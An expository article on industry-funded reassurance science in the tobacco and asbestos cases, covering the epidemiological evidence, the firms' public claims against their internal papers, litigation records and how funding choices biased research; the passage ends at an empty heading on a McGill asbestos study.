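# Industry-funded reassurance science in the tobacco and asbestos cases

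## The hazards of tobacco and asbestos, and the records of what the firms did

Reassurance science is research, sound or unsound, that a company pays for or promotes to support a public claim that its product is safe or that nobody has shown it to be harmful. Cigarette makers and asbestos firms in the United States, Britain and Canada relied on such research for much of the twentieth century. Their cases are the best documented because lawsuits later forced companies in both industries to hand over huge quantities of internal papers. Critics of other industries, including AI, now use the two cases as a standard of comparison.

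The public claims, here called assurances, either asserted safety or said only that harm was unproven. *Mechanisms of influence* (Freeman, Vittiglia and Winstanley, 2019) describes assurances of the first kind in early studies of second-hand smoke by researchers with tobacco ties, nearly all of whom concluded that it did no harm. Time's *Smoking and Cancer--in Dogs* reported an assurance of the second kind, in which tobacco spokesmen granted that heavy smokers died of lung cancer at 20 times the rate of non-smokers but called this a mere "statistical association".

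Good evidence of harm refutes the claim that a product is safe. The claim that harm is "not proven" is about the state of the evidence, so whether it is true depends on when it was made and how much proof the speaker demands. A careful scientist could have said it of cigarettes in 1950, but not in 1964. Anyone who calls such an assurance false therefore needs to know when the evidence arrived.

### The diseases and the delay

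Smoking causes lung cancer, several other cancers, heart disease, chronic bronchitis and emphysema. Asbestos is a commercial name for a group of heat-resistant fibrous minerals that manufacturers put into insulation, brake linings, cement and textiles. People who inhale the fibres may develop asbestosis (a scarring of the lungs), lung cancer, or mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lung or abdomen that is very rare in people without asbestos exposure.

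Asbestos minerals belong to two families. Chrysotile, or white asbestos, has curly fibres and has made up most of the world's asbestos trade, much of it from Quebec. The amphiboles, of which the main commercial types are crocidolite (blue) and amosite (brown), have straight, needle-like fibres that persist longer in the lung. In a 2000 review, Hodgson and Darnton estimated that, for the same exposure, the risk of mesothelioma was roughly 100 times as high for amosite as for chrysotile, and roughly 500 times as high for crocidolite. A chrysotile producer that blamed the other fibres could therefore point to a real scientific difference. But the gap for lung cancer is much narrower and less certain, and the International Agency for Research on Cancer classes every form of asbestos as a human carcinogen.

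Tobacco and asbestos both cause illness decades after exposure begins. Proctor, in *The history of the discovery of the cigarette–lung cancer link*, puts the lag between smoking and death at about 25 years, and mesothelioma commonly appears 30 to 40 years after first exposure to asbestos. A firm could therefore sell either product for a generation before the deaths became noticeable. A survey of current workers would miss most of the cancers, because the men who fell ill had usually retired or changed jobs. An executive who vouched for the product could also expect to have left before anyone could contradict him.

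### How researchers measured the risk

Nobody could ethically assign people to smoke or to breathe asbestos dust, so the human evidence came from observation. In a case-control study, researchers begin with people who have the disease, find comparable people who do not, and ask both groups about their past exposure. In a cohort study, they begin with exposed and unexposed people and follow both groups to see who falls ill. A cohort study takes longer and needs far more people, but the researchers record the exposure before the disease appears, so faulty memory cannot distort it. The usual result of either kind of study is a relative risk, which is the rate of disease among the exposed divided by the rate among the unexposed. A relative risk of 1 means no difference, and 2 means double the rate.

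Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, compared patients in twenty London hospitals. They found 2 non-smokers among 649 men with lung cancer and 27 among 649 men of the same ages with other illnesses.

| Men | Smokers | Non-smokers | Smokers per non-smoker |
|---|---|---|---|
| With lung cancer | 647 | 2 | 323.5 |
| With other diseases | 622 | 27 | 23.0 |

Dividing 323.5 by 23.0 gives an odds ratio of about 14, which is close to the relative risk because lung cancer is uncommon. The figures do not give the rate of lung cancer among smokers, because Doll and Hill chose how many patients without lung cancer to include. Thun, in *When truth is unwelcome*, gives the same odds ratio, and nearly 7 for the large American study that Ernest Wynder and Evarts Graham published the same year. He notes that the method for calculating such ratios did not yet exist, so readers in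 1950 saw neither number.

The ratio of 14 is imprecise because only two of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers. If four had been, the ratio would have been 7. Doll and Hill had firmer evidence in how much the men smoked. Of the smokers with lung cancer, 26 per cent had smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5 per cent of the smokers in the comparison group.

Doll and Hill also checked whether their interviewers, who nearly always knew which patients had cancer, had pressed those patients harder about smoking. The interviewers had questioned 209 people whom they wrongly believed to have lung cancer. These people's smoking habits were like those of the other patients without the disease, which would not have happened if the interviewers had been inflating the answers. Doll and Hill allowed that an association need not mean that smoking causes cancer, but pointed out that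 the habit always came before the illness and that they could not think of any common cause of both. They concluded that smoking was an important factor in lung cancer.

Relative risk measures how strongly an exposure is associated with a disease, not how many people it kills. In the seven cohort studies that the US Surgeon General's committee combined in 1964, cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers and of coronary artery disease at 1.7 times the rate. But because coronary disease is so common, it accounted for 45 per cent of the smokers' excess deaths, while lung cancer accounted for 16 per cent.

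### Smoking, 1950 to 1964

German researchers had published case-control studies before Doll and Hill, in 1939 and 1943. Few English-language scientists cited them until much later, partly because of the war, according to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*. In 1950 five such studies appeared within nine months. Doctors resisted the conclusion, and Thun says this was largely because most of them smoked. They found the results provocative but not conclusive, and the studies immediately prompted larger cohort studies. In one of these, Doll and Hill followed 40,701 British doctors (*Epidemiological science and cancer control*).

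Laboratory evidence followed in 1953. Wynder, Graham and Adele Croninger condensed cigarette smoke into tar and painted it onto the shaved backs of mice for many months. According to the Cancer Research Institute's *Smoke Screens*, 44 per cent of the mice developed skin cancer. The experiment could not prove on its own that smoking causes lung cancer in people, because mouse skin differs from human lung tissue. But it showed that something in the smoke could produce tumours, which countered the claim that the association was only statistical. *Life* and *Time* covered the experiment, cigarette companies' share prices fell sharply, and in December 1953 the heads of six of the companies met in New York to plan a response.

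The Surgeon General, Luther Terry, released his advisory committee's report on 11 January 1964. The National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health* explains that he chose a Saturday to limit the effect on the stock market and get coverage in the Sunday papers. The committee reviewed 29 case-control studies of lung cancer, all but one of which linked the disease to smoking, and seven cohort studies covering 1,123,000 men. In the chapter *Summaries and Conclusions*, it judged that smoking causes lung cancer in men, and that the risk is nine to ten times as high for average smokers as for non-smokers, and at least twenty times as high for heavy smokers.

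The committee used a different standard for heart disease. It said, accurately at the time, that smoking had not been proven to cause coronary deaths, but advised that it was more prudent to assume a causal link than to wait for certainty.

Proctor argues that scientists had established by the end of the 1950s that smoking causes lung cancer, and that the 1964 report was an anticlimax. If so, "not proven" was already false by 1960. Yet he also cites a poll from that year in which only a third of American doctors called smoking a major cause of lung cancer, and 43 per cent smoked regularly. Most doctors do not read epidemiology as part of their work, so for a few years an honest physician could have been behind the evidence without anyone deceiving him.

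### Asbestos, 1930 to 1964

The hazards of asbestos took longer to establish, and the argument moved from one disease to the next. In 1930 two British factory inspectors, E. R. A. Merewether and C. W. Price, reported on a survey of asbestos textile factories. Merewether had examined 363 workers and found lung scarring in 95, about a quarter, and the proportion was much higher among those with the longest service. Parliament received the report in March, and dust regulations for the industry followed in 1931. From then on nobody could plausibly say that heavy asbestos dust was harmless, but it was still unclear whether it caused cancer, whether lighter exposures were dangerous, and which kinds of fibre were to blame.

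Pathologists described scattered cases of lung cancer in asbestos workers from the mid-1930s. These reports were weak evidence, because lung cancer was rising in the whole population. In the 1940s, tumours appeared in animal experiments that asbestos firms financed at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State. In the British factory inspectorate's report for 1947, Merewether compared deaths with asbestosis to deaths with silicosis, the scarring caused by silica dust. Of the 235 people who had died with asbestosis, 31 (13 per cent) had lung cancer, against little more than 1 per cent of those who had died with silicosis. Doll's 1955 study of an English asbestos factory, whose publication the company tried to prevent, gave stronger statistical evidence of the excess of lung cancer.

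In 1960 J. C. Wagner and two colleagues in South Africa described 33 cases of mesothelioma, nearly all in people with some connection to the crocidolite fields of the Cape. Several had never worked with asbestos but had lived near the mines. The findings linked a very rare cancer to asbestos and suggested that modest exposures could cause it. However, crocidolite is an amphibole, and the paper did not settle whether chrysotile also caused the disease.

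Irving Selikoff, a New York chest physician, published the next major study with Jacob Churg and E. Cuyler Hammond in 1964. The industry and its defenders went on to attack him for decades. The three men used union records to trace 632 insulation workers who had entered the trade before 1943. By the end of 1962, 45 of the workers had died of cancer of the lung or pleura (the lung's lining), nearly seven times the 6.6 expected from national death rates. These workers handled asbestos intermittently and had never worked in a mine or an asbestos mill. Of the 255 deaths in the group, four were from mesothelioma.

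Researchers could find smokers in any hospital ward, but to study asbestos workers they usually needed lists of employees, dust measurements and medical files, which the employers held. Selikoff used the union's records instead. This difference in access is probably part of the reason the smoking question took fourteen years to move from the large case-control studies to an official verdict, while it took thirty-four years to get from Merewether and Price to Selikoff's study of insulation workers.

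### How the internal papers became public

Most of what outsiders know about the firms' private conduct comes from lawsuits. Before any trial, American courts require each side to hand over relevant documents that the other side requests. This procedure, called discovery, can force a company sued for hiding a danger to produce its own letters, minutes and unpublished studies.

The largest release of records concerned tobacco. The cigarette companies settled with Minnesota in May 1998 and with 46 other states that November, in the Master Settlement Agreement. The settlements required them to make public the documents they had produced in the litigation, and the University of California, San Francisco now keeps well over ten million of these in an online archive. The November agreement also closed the Council for Tobacco Research, which the companies had founded in 1954 as the Tobacco Industry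 Research Committee to fund research jointly.

The asbestos companies' papers came out piecemeal, through thousands of separate lawsuits rather than a settlement on that scale. The best known are the Sumner Simpson papers, letters that the president of Raybestos-Manhattan, a maker of brake linings and asbestos textiles, exchanged in the 1930s and 1940s with other executives in the industry, including some at Johns-Manville. Lawyers for injured workers obtained them in the late 1970s. Many asbestos documents are now in ToxicDocs, a free searchable archive that Chowkwanyun, Markowitz and Rosner run from Columbia University and the City University of New York (*Toxic Docs*, 2018). Undark's *In ToxicDocs.org, a Treasure Trove of Industry Secrets* reported that the archive opened with 20 million pages on six substances and grew out of documents that the historians Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner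 had gathered over years of research.

Lawyers chose much of this evidence, which is a serious weakness. A plaintiff's lawyer requests documents that might help the client, then keeps and shares the ones that do. An alarming letter is used in trial after trial, while routine memos about ventilation stay in a warehouse. Other gaps favor the companies, which withheld papers under legal privilege and could destroy others before anyone asked for them. The problem is worse for asbestos. Researchers can search the tobacco archive widely and get some idea of what an ordinary file looked like, but for many asbestos firms they have little beyond what someone once wanted to show a jury.

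Several of the historians who interpret the papers have also worked for one side. The Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *Pulling Back the Curtain on Industrial Toxins* reports that Rosner and Markowitz have testified in more than 30 cases for people exposed to industrial toxins. Proctor, the source of much of the smoking chronology above, has testified against cigarette makers. The Nation's *Big Tobacco and the Historians* describes the companies' attorneys pursuing him with subpoenas, including one for an unpublished manuscript. Schachtman Law, a lawyer's blog critical of ToxicDocs, complained that the site did not name Rosner and Markowitz as its authors or sponsors, although the citation that ToxicDocs asks users to give includes both names. The cigarette companies also hired historians to tell juries that the public had long known the risks of smoking.

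None of this makes a genuine letter false. Anyone can check the scanned page to see whether a historian has quoted it fairly, which readers usually can't do with a witness's opinion. But the selection limits what the papers can show. They are good evidence of what a particular executive knew or did on a given date, but poor evidence of how often companies behaved that way. They are even weaker evidence about firms whose products turned out to be harmless, because few people sued those firms and their internal records stayed private.

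## What the firms said in public and in private

### The Plaza Hotel meeting and the Frank Statement

The cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel on 14 or 15 December 1953 (accounts differ). According to the Los Angeles Times (1994), they came from American Tobacco, R. J. Reynolds, Philip Morris, Benson & Hedges, U.S. Tobacco and Brown & Williamson, and they met John Hill, a founder of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. Liggett & Myers, another large manufacturer, did not take part. Hill's firm already worked for the steel, oil and aircraft industries, and the historian Allan Brandt, in *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*, calls it the country's most influential public relations firm.

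Hill advised the companies to do more than deny the charge. PR Watch's *How Hill & Knowlton Pioneered Unsound Science* quotes Brandt, who explains that Hill wanted the industry to become a major sponsor of medical research. Paying for new studies implied that the existing ones were not good enough, and it let the companies appear to take part in the science instead of attacking it.

In a memo of 24 December, which PBS's *A Council of War* reproduces, the public relations firm called the matter "a serious problem of public relations". Another paper in its files from that year reads, "There is only one problem—confidence, and how to establish it", and calls for freeing millions of smokers from "guilty fear". Publicists would naturally see the matter that way, so these papers are poor evidence of whether the executives thought cigarettes caused cancer. They are better evidence of the research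 programme's purpose, because the firm wrote them before the companies had funded any studies through the programme.

The companies then set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC). Hill & Knowlton ran it from one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building (TobaccoTactics, *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*). On 4 January 1954 the companies announced the committee in "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement that Hill & Knowlton had drafted. It ran in 448 newspapers in 258 cities and reached an estimated 43 million people, although some sources count fewer newspapers.

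The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Universities and Tobacco* reprints much of the text. The companies wrote that they believed their products "are not injurious to health". They cited "distinguished authorities" for the view that nobody had proved smoking to be a cause of lung cancer and that the experts disagreed about what caused it. They also promised to cooperate closely with public health officials and to help pay for research "into all phases of tobacco use and health", under a scientist of national repute and a board of advisers with no interest in the industry. They accepted people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business".

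In January 1954, the companies' claim that authorities disagreed about smoking was defensible but one-sided. Doll and Hill had called smoking an important factor, but most doctors were still unconvinced, and the first results of the big cohort studies were months away. However, some of the authorities the companies had in mind thought the charge against smoking might have merit and only wanted more research. The companies' promises are easier to judge because they concerned what the companies would do.

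### What the companies' own scientists wrote

Internal papers from the next 25 years show scientists inside the industry taking a different view from its spokesmen.

| Year | In public | In private |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | Paul Hahn, president of American Tobacco: there is no proof that anyone's lung cancer came from tobacco | Claude Teague, chemist at R. J. Reynolds: clinical studies tend to confirm that heavy, prolonged smoking is related to lung cancer |
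| 1957–58 | George Weissman of Philip Morris: there is "not one shred of conclusive evidence" | British industry scientists: all but one of the people they met in North America believed that smoking causes lung cancer |
| 1959–61 | Lewis Gruber, chairman of Lorillard: "I believe in the innocence of our products" | Liggett & Myers memo: cigarette tobacco contains materials that cause and promote cancer |
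| 1962–63 | R. J. Reynolds, to a schoolteacher: science has not established a direct causal link with any human disease | Alan Rodgman, chemist at R. J. Reynolds: the evidence against smoking is "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant" |
| 1978 | Philip Morris booklet: cigarettes "have never been proven unsafe" | Lorillard scientist: the habit "can never be safe" |

Some of these pairs are more damaging than others. Teague had read 78 papers for his survey, but he was a young chemist, he called the animal tests inconclusive, and he did not work for Hahn. Edwin Jacobs, a lawyer for the industry, later recalled that many of its officials in 1953 expected the charges to prove false, so they may well have been sincere.

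The 1958 report is stronger evidence. Three scientists from British tobacco companies spent about a month visiting laboratories in the United States and Canada, then wrote up what they heard for their employers, which included British American Tobacco, the parent of Brown & Williamson. They counted smoking as a cause of lung cancer even if it acted indirectly, as one necessary link in a chain of events. They had met university scientists as well as company ones, so the report doesn't show what the industry's staff alone believed. But by 1958 the owner of an American cigarette company had been told in writing that nearly all the people best placed to know thought smoking caused lung cancer.

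Reynolds is the clearest case because both statements came from the same company within about a year, in 1962 and 1963. Rodgman had spent years identifying carcinogens in the smoke of Reynolds's Camel cigarettes and later became director of research. The company had his report, though whoever answered the teacher may not have read it.

### Doubt as a policy

In 1958 the companies created a second body, the Tobacco Institute, to handle lobbying and publicity, which allowed the TIRC to present itself as purely scientific. After the Surgeon General's report, the Institute continued to argue that smoking had not been proven harmful, telling readers of a 1968 booklet that nobody had found scientific proof "to convict smoking as a hazard to health".

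In 1969 someone at Brown & Williamson drafted an internal proposal for a publicity campaign on smoking and health, and described it like a marketing plan for an ordinary consumer good. The writer wrote that "doubt is our product", with the general public as the customer and the anti-cigarette facts already in people's minds as the competition. The same person conceded that the company had no information to support a claim that cigarettes were good for anyone's health.

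The author was proposing a campaign, not reporting on one, and he said that its message should be the truth, well stated. People often quote the line as a confession of lying, but that goes too far. The paper is revealing because he chose doubt on the grounds that it would sell, without first asking whether the evidence left much room for it.

In 1972 Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, wrote to its president that the industry's strategy for nearly twenty years had included "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". He thought this had worked in court and in politics but was failing with the public, who needed "ready made credible alternatives" to the view that smoking causes cancer. The alternatives he suggested were that smokers differ from other people in their constitution and that many factors contribute to the diseases. Panzer was a senior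 officer describing settled practice to his superior, so his memo is better evidence than the more famous one.

### The Frank Statement's promises and public belief

Public health researchers compared the promises in the Frank Statement with the companies' later statements and actions, and concluded that the companies had broken every promise examined. Until 1999, the companies maintained that smoking had not been proven harmful. That October, Philip Morris announced on its website that there was an "overwhelming medical and scientific consensus" that smoking causes lung cancer and other diseases. The following February, during a dispute over a shareholder resolution, the company told the Securities and Exchange Commission, in a letter sent on its behalf, that the website did not amount to an admission that cigarettes cause illness.

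The companies spent heavily on research, but much of the work they funded through the TIRC had little to do with smoking. They also failed to keep their promise to share what they learned. Clarence Cook Little, the TIRC's scientific director, said on television in 1955 that if anyone found a cancer-causing agent in cigarettes, the finding "would be made public immediately". But Rodgman recorded in 1962 that much of Reynolds's data remained unpublished because it concerned carcinogens or patentable material.

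The researchers also searched a federal database of more than 63,000 papers on smoking for the names of 29 industry executives and scientists, and found fewer than 100 matching papers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since nobody expects a company president to publish in medical journals. The documents may also not be representative, because many came from a set of 116 that Connecticut's lawyers had put together for their lawsuit against the industry. But the evidence that the companies broke their promises does not depend on a few lurid memos, because anyone can check their public denials in newspapers and annual reports.

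The effect on smokers is harder to establish. In January 1954, the month of the advertisement, Gallup asked Americans whether smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, and 41 per cent said yes. By September 1999, 92 per cent said yes. In between, the companies' own surveys found plenty of uncertainty. In a 1970 study for Reynolds, 68 per cent of smokers either agreed that smoking in moderation was safe or said they did not know.

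None of these polls compares people who saw the Frank Statement with people who did not. News coverage, doctors' advice and the warnings on cigarette packets from 1966 onward all influenced opinion in the same years. The polls are consistent with a campaign that delayed acceptance of the evidence, but we can't measure the delay from them.

### Silence about asbestos

The asbestos companies first tried to keep the hazards of asbestos dust out of print. In September 1935 the editor of *Asbestos*, the industry's trade magazine, asked Sumner Simpson of Raybestos-Manhattan for permission to run an article about them. She reminded him that he had always asked the magazine to publish nothing on the subject "for certain obvious reasons", and that it had complied. The Multinational Monitor (1987) prints parts of the exchange that followed. Simpson wrote to Vandiver Brown, the secretary of Johns-Manville,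 that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Brown agreed, and suggested that if an article had to appear, it should use American data rather than English.

Simpson and Brown's policy was to make no public claims, so they were not contradicting any of their own. Scientists could already read about asbestosis in Merewether and Price's survey, which the British government had published five years earlier. But few American asbestos workers or their doctors would have read a British factory inspectors' report, and the trade magazine did not mention the disease. The letters also show that two rival companies agreed on the policy, so it did not come only from one man's caution.

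### The Asbestos Information Association

Staying silent stopped working for asbestos firms in the 1960s, after Selikoff's studies drew press coverage. In late 1970 eight companies founded the Asbestos Information Association, modelled on a similar British committee. British firms had pioneered many of the industry's marketing methods, according to *Getting Away with Murder*, published by the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat, which campaigns against asbestos. ToxicDocs' *Asbestos Information Association* presents the association's appeals for members and identifies Johns-Manville as the source of its seed money. The association worked through Hill & Knowlton, the agency that had helped create the TIRC.

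In an early decision, the board of the Asbestos Information Association declined to condemn the use of asbestos in cloth for women's coats. Selikoff had asked it to do so because he thought the cloth might endanger both the people who made the coats and the women who wore them. In a May 1971 memo to its directors, the association gave the cloth's Italian origin as its first reason (Asbestos Information Association, 1971).

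The association's largest campaign was over the first permanent asbestos rule from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the new federal workplace regulator. The Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA's Asbestos Standard Quotes* records that OSHA proposed a label reading "may cause asbestosis and cancer" for products containing more than 5 per cent asbestos. The Cry Wolf Project also quotes Matthew Swetonic, the association's executive secretary, who testified on 15 March 1972 that such a label would finish off several major product lines and would imply a danger to customers where "no such hazard exists". Cry Wolf Project documents show that the day before, the pipe maker Certain-Teed, one of whose executives had been the association's president, told OSHA that it had taken the word "cancer" out of the warning sign. The company called the word a scare tactic and said that "much more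 should be known" about the relationship between cancer and asbestos.

Fifteen months later, Swetonic told a trade group in Virginia that there was "no doubt" that inhaling substantial amounts of asbestos could cause lung disease, including two forms of cancer (*A Presentation Before the Asbestos Textile Institute*, 1973). He had more than 2,000 medical papers on file. He accused Selikoff of inflating the likely death toll by applying the insulation workers' death rate to everyone in the industry, but accepted that those workers were dying as fast as Selikoff said. The association itself estimated that about 25,000 past and present workers had died or would die of asbestos disease, 20,000 of them in the insulation trades.

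The contradiction here is less clear than the one at Reynolds. Swetonic had told OSHA that customers were safe, and he told the trade group much the same about the general public, so he may have believed it. His speech conflicts more sharply with the letter from Certain-Teed, but the two came from different people at different times. Still, most of those 2,000 papers must have existed by March 1972, and a company with a leading role in the association almost certainly knew about them.

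In June 1972 OSHA adopted a label with the warning that breathing asbestos dust "may cause serious bodily harm", but with no mention of asbestosis or cancer. OSHA also set the limit for dust in the air at five fibres per cubic centimetre. Its research counterpart, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, had recommended a limit of two, which OSHA put off until 1976. According to the Cry Wolf Project, Swetonic had testified that perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of manufacturing could not meet the lower limit at any price.

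Swetonic claimed that OSHA had fully accepted the industry's position on nine of the rule's eleven main requirements and about half of it on a tenth. When trade unions sued for a tougher rule, the association sided with OSHA in court, which he called a somewhat unique position for an industry. Lobbyists often take credit for results, and he did not say which nine requirements he meant. But the industry did get the label change it had asked for, so workers handling the product would not learn from the packaging that it could give them cancer.

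Swetonic also reported good news from a survey of more than 2,000 Americans in the spring of 1973. Only 22 per cent knew of any health hazard from asbestos, and most of those thought it affected only people who worked with asbestos. He told the textile makers that they would win the battle over publicity "when the press ceases to print anything about asbestos at all", which Simpson had also wanted in 1935.

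### Judge Kessler's ruling and the companies' defence

Most of the tobacco papers in this section became evidence in *United States v. Philip Morris*. The Justice Department sued the cigarette companies in 1999 under a federal racketeering law that Congress had written to fight organised crime. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the companies had conspired for about fifty years to deceive the public. Her opinion of more than 1,600 pages covered the diseases smoking causes, addiction, second-hand smoke, "light" cigarettes and marketing to young people. She called the TIRC "a sophisticated public relations vehicle", as quoted by TobaccoTactics.

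The tobacco companies argued that their executives had been giving an honest opinion when they said it was an open question whether smoking caused cancer. They said that reputable scientists had doubted the link in the 1950s, that statistics alone could not prove causation, and that nobody had worked out exactly how smoke produced a tumour. With the help of paid historians, they also argued that smokers had always known the risks.

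Caution was reasonable in 1954, but by 1963 Reynolds's own chemist had called the evidence overwhelming. It is hard to see what new uncertainty could have justified Geoffrey Bible, the chairman of Philip Morris, in saying in 1998 that he did not know whether anyone had died from smoking. The demand for a complete mechanism was also too strict, because doctors accept many causes of disease long before they can explain how they work. Kessler rejected the defence. In 2009 an appeals court upheld most of her ruling and found that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect deliberate fraud.

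### Why the private record matters, and why it arrives late

Kessler could reject the defence because she had the companies' files. A false public statement may have an innocent explanation, such as that the speaker had not read the research, had weighed it badly, or had set an unusually high standard of proof. A private statement to the contrary rules out most of these explanations. The writer usually wasn't trying to persuade the public, and admitting that the product was dangerous went against his employer's interest, so he had little reason to write it unless he believed it.

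The private statement must also come from someone who knew the evidence, and it must address the same claim as the public statement and date from about the same time. A single gloomy memo may show only that people within a large company disagreed. The case is much stronger when the warning reached the people who approved the public message, or when several informed employees reached the same conclusion over a number of years. In 1982, Raybestos-Manhattan was still disputing what its president's letters could prove. That year, in *Gold v. Johns-Manville Sales Corp*, Judge Harold Ackerman considered the company's request to dispose of claims for punitive damages without a trial, or to try them separately. The injured workers relied on the Simpson papers to support those claims.

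The letters were by then 47 years old. A plaintiff can demand a company's papers only after someone has fallen ill, connected the illness with the product and filed a suit, and for both products the illness alone took decades to develop. Lawyers then fought over privilege, and many cases settled before the documents became public. Leaks were rare. The best known came in 1994, when a professor in California received thousands of pages that a paralegal had copied at a law firm working for Brown & Williamson.

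Companies have also learned from the tobacco and asbestos cases that plaintiffs can obtain internal documents through discovery. An executive who expects to be sued has a reason to telephone instead of writing, or to avoid asking the company's scientists questions whose answers he doesn't want on file. The absence of incriminating documents is therefore weaker evidence of good faith today than it would have been in 1953.

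Outsiders had reason to suspect the cigarette companies before the archives opened, however. In 1958 the American Cancer Society publicly accused the TIRC of existing to deny and mislead. In 1960 Little testified in open court that the TIRC had conducted no studies of tobacco smoke, although the companies had promised research into all phases of tobacco use and health in 1954.

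## Choosing which scientists and questions to fund

The cigarette companies could keep the TIRC away from tobacco smoke by choosing a scientific director with other interests and letting him decide what the committee should study. They did not have to reject awkward proposals one by one. Clarence Cook Little, who took the job in 1954, was an eminent geneticist. He had been president of two universities, had founded a laboratory in Maine that bred mice for research, and had run the organisation that became the American Cancer Society. He had also spent decades studying inherited cancer in mice, and before any cigarette company paid him, he already believed that heredity strongly influenced who got the disease.

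### How the TIRC awarded its grants

The companies paid into a common fund. Scientists at universities, hospitals and research institutes applied for grants, and a Scientific Advisory Board of outside scientists reviewed the applications with Little and chose which to fund. Grantees ran their own studies and could publish what they found. Warner (1991), who is critical of the programme, describes the reviewers as independent scientists in *Tobacco industry scientific advisors*. The system stayed much the same after 1964, when the companies renamed the committee the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR).

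The bias lay in the choice of subjects. According to TobaccoTactics, Little listed the TIRC's research areas in 1959 as heredity, infection, nutrition, hormones, nervous strain and environmental factors. These are all reasonable subjects for cancer research, since some viruses cause cancer and some people inherit a higher risk. But a study of hormones can't show whether cigarettes cause lung cancer, whatever its result.

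People close to the industry noticed this early. In a 1958 document, Liggett & Myers complained that the board was supporting, "almost without exception", projects with no direct bearing on smoking and lung cancer. In 1963 Covington & Burling, a law firm that worked for the Tobacco Institute, said that most of the research was diffuse and not designed specifically to test the case against cigarettes. Neither firm had an obvious reason to disparage the committee in private.

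From the mid-1960s the CTR also handled separate funding for "special projects", which bypassed the scientific board. The industry's lawyers chose the scientists and the topics, often with future lawsuits or hearings in mind. In 1978 Robert Seligman, a research executive at Philip Morris, wrote up a meeting at which one of those lawyers had explained the arrangement. According to Seligman's notes, special projects were the best way to spend the money, and the CTR had acted as a "front" for them. A reader who saw the council's name at the end of a paper might not know whether scientists or lawyers had approved the funding.

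The industry reported spending more than $300 million through the TIRC and CTR over about 40 years, an average of about $7.5 million a year. By 1991 the CTR was spending $18 million a year, according to Time's *Smoke Gets In Their Eyes*. The companies publicised the totals and argued that even research on this scale had not produced conclusive evidence against smoking. They also advertised their more distinguished grantees. *When researchers accept funding from the tobacco industry* describes the CTR boasting that it had helped to pay for Baruj Benacerraf's Nobel prize-winning immunology research, which did not address the safety of cigarettes but gave the council prestige.

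### What the grantees thought about smoking

In 1991 K. Michael Cummings of the Roswell Park Cancer Institute in Buffalo and three colleagues published *What scientists funded by the tobacco industry believe about the hazards*, a survey of scientists with CTR grants. The vast majority considered smoking an addiction that causes many serious and often fatal diseases. Time reported that 93 per cent of the scientists "strongly believe" that smoking causes most lung-cancer deaths.

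The survey came 27 years after the Surgeon General's report, when almost any medical researcher would have given the same answer, so it can't show what the first grantees thought in the 1950s. Scientists who take tobacco money also have some reason to sound firm when a cancer institute asks them about smoking. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that the CTR had bought its grantees' opinions.

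The industry answered that it sponsored studies without regard to their results. This may well have been true, and it helps explain how the companies gained from funding scientists who disagreed with them. A cigarette maker had no stake in how an immunology experiment came out, but it could announce the grant and say that the smoking question was still under study. A grantee who thought cigarettes were deadly did not undermine that message unless he spoke up, and his project gave him no occasion to. Warner notes that the scientific board had never publicly opposed the industry's position.

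Cummings told Time that CTR grantees should ask themselves about the value of their research. Some of it was valuable, and a scientist could reasonably say that tobacco profits were better spent on useful work than on advertising. This defends the research but does not address how the industry could benefit from funding it. Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate*, a news feature from the 1990s, reports critics' concern that researchers who kept their independence could still help the industry suggest that scientists had doubts about the hazards of smoking.

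### Industrial selection

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how money can bias a whole field while every scientist in it stays honest. In what the paper calls industrial selection, a sponsor finds scientists whose methods or questions already tend to give results it likes, and pays them to do more of the same. This works only if scientists differ in their methods to begin with and the field rewards those who produce the most. Most rules on research funding are meant to stop a sponsor from corrupting a researcher, which industrial selection does not require.

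One example is a class of drugs for irregular heartbeat. Irregular beats often come before a fatal heart attack, so many cardiologists assumed that suppressing them would save lives. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who had proposed the idea, warned in 1979 that the drugs could make the heart's rhythm worse. His group judged the drugs by whether patients survived, while Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged them by whether irregular beats became less frequent. Trials that measured irregular beats took days or weeks, while survival trials took years and cost far more.

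The drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle, and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the drugs. Scientists who kept to the companies' preferred method, counting irregular beats, published a great deal and later wrote textbooks and sat on the agency's advisory panels. The method gradually became standard, even among researchers with no company money. Winkle then found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, and the companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs sharply increased the risk of death. By one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

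Holman and Bruner point out that Morganroth recommended the same methods in 1986 as he had in 1978, before he worked with the companies. This is good evidence that the money did not change his mind, but weaker evidence that it had no effect on him, because Winkle's experience showed what a researcher could lose by changing his mind.

They then simulated communities of 20 scientists who weigh evidence rationally and are not swayed by funding. The scientists choose between a treatment that works 50 per cent of the time and one that works 45 per cent of the time, but their methods make each treatment look somewhat better or worse than it is. In one version, a company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes the worse treatment appear to work more than 48 per cent of the time. If a scientist who runs 75 trials a round gets money for 100 more, and nobody else gets any, his colleagues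 see more than twice as much of his data. He also becomes more than twice as likely to train the next newcomer, who copies his method. The more the company spent in these simulations, the less often the community settled on the better treatment.

In the simulation, adding a public funding agency made things worse if the agency simply funded the most productive scientists, because the company had already made the scientists it funded productive. The agency helped when it ignored company-funded work in judging applicants. A simulation can show that industrial selection is possible, but not how common it is.

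The choice of Little fits the pattern closely. The TIRC's ordinary grants fit it less well, because most went to scientists who were not studying smoking.

### The McGill study of asbestos miners

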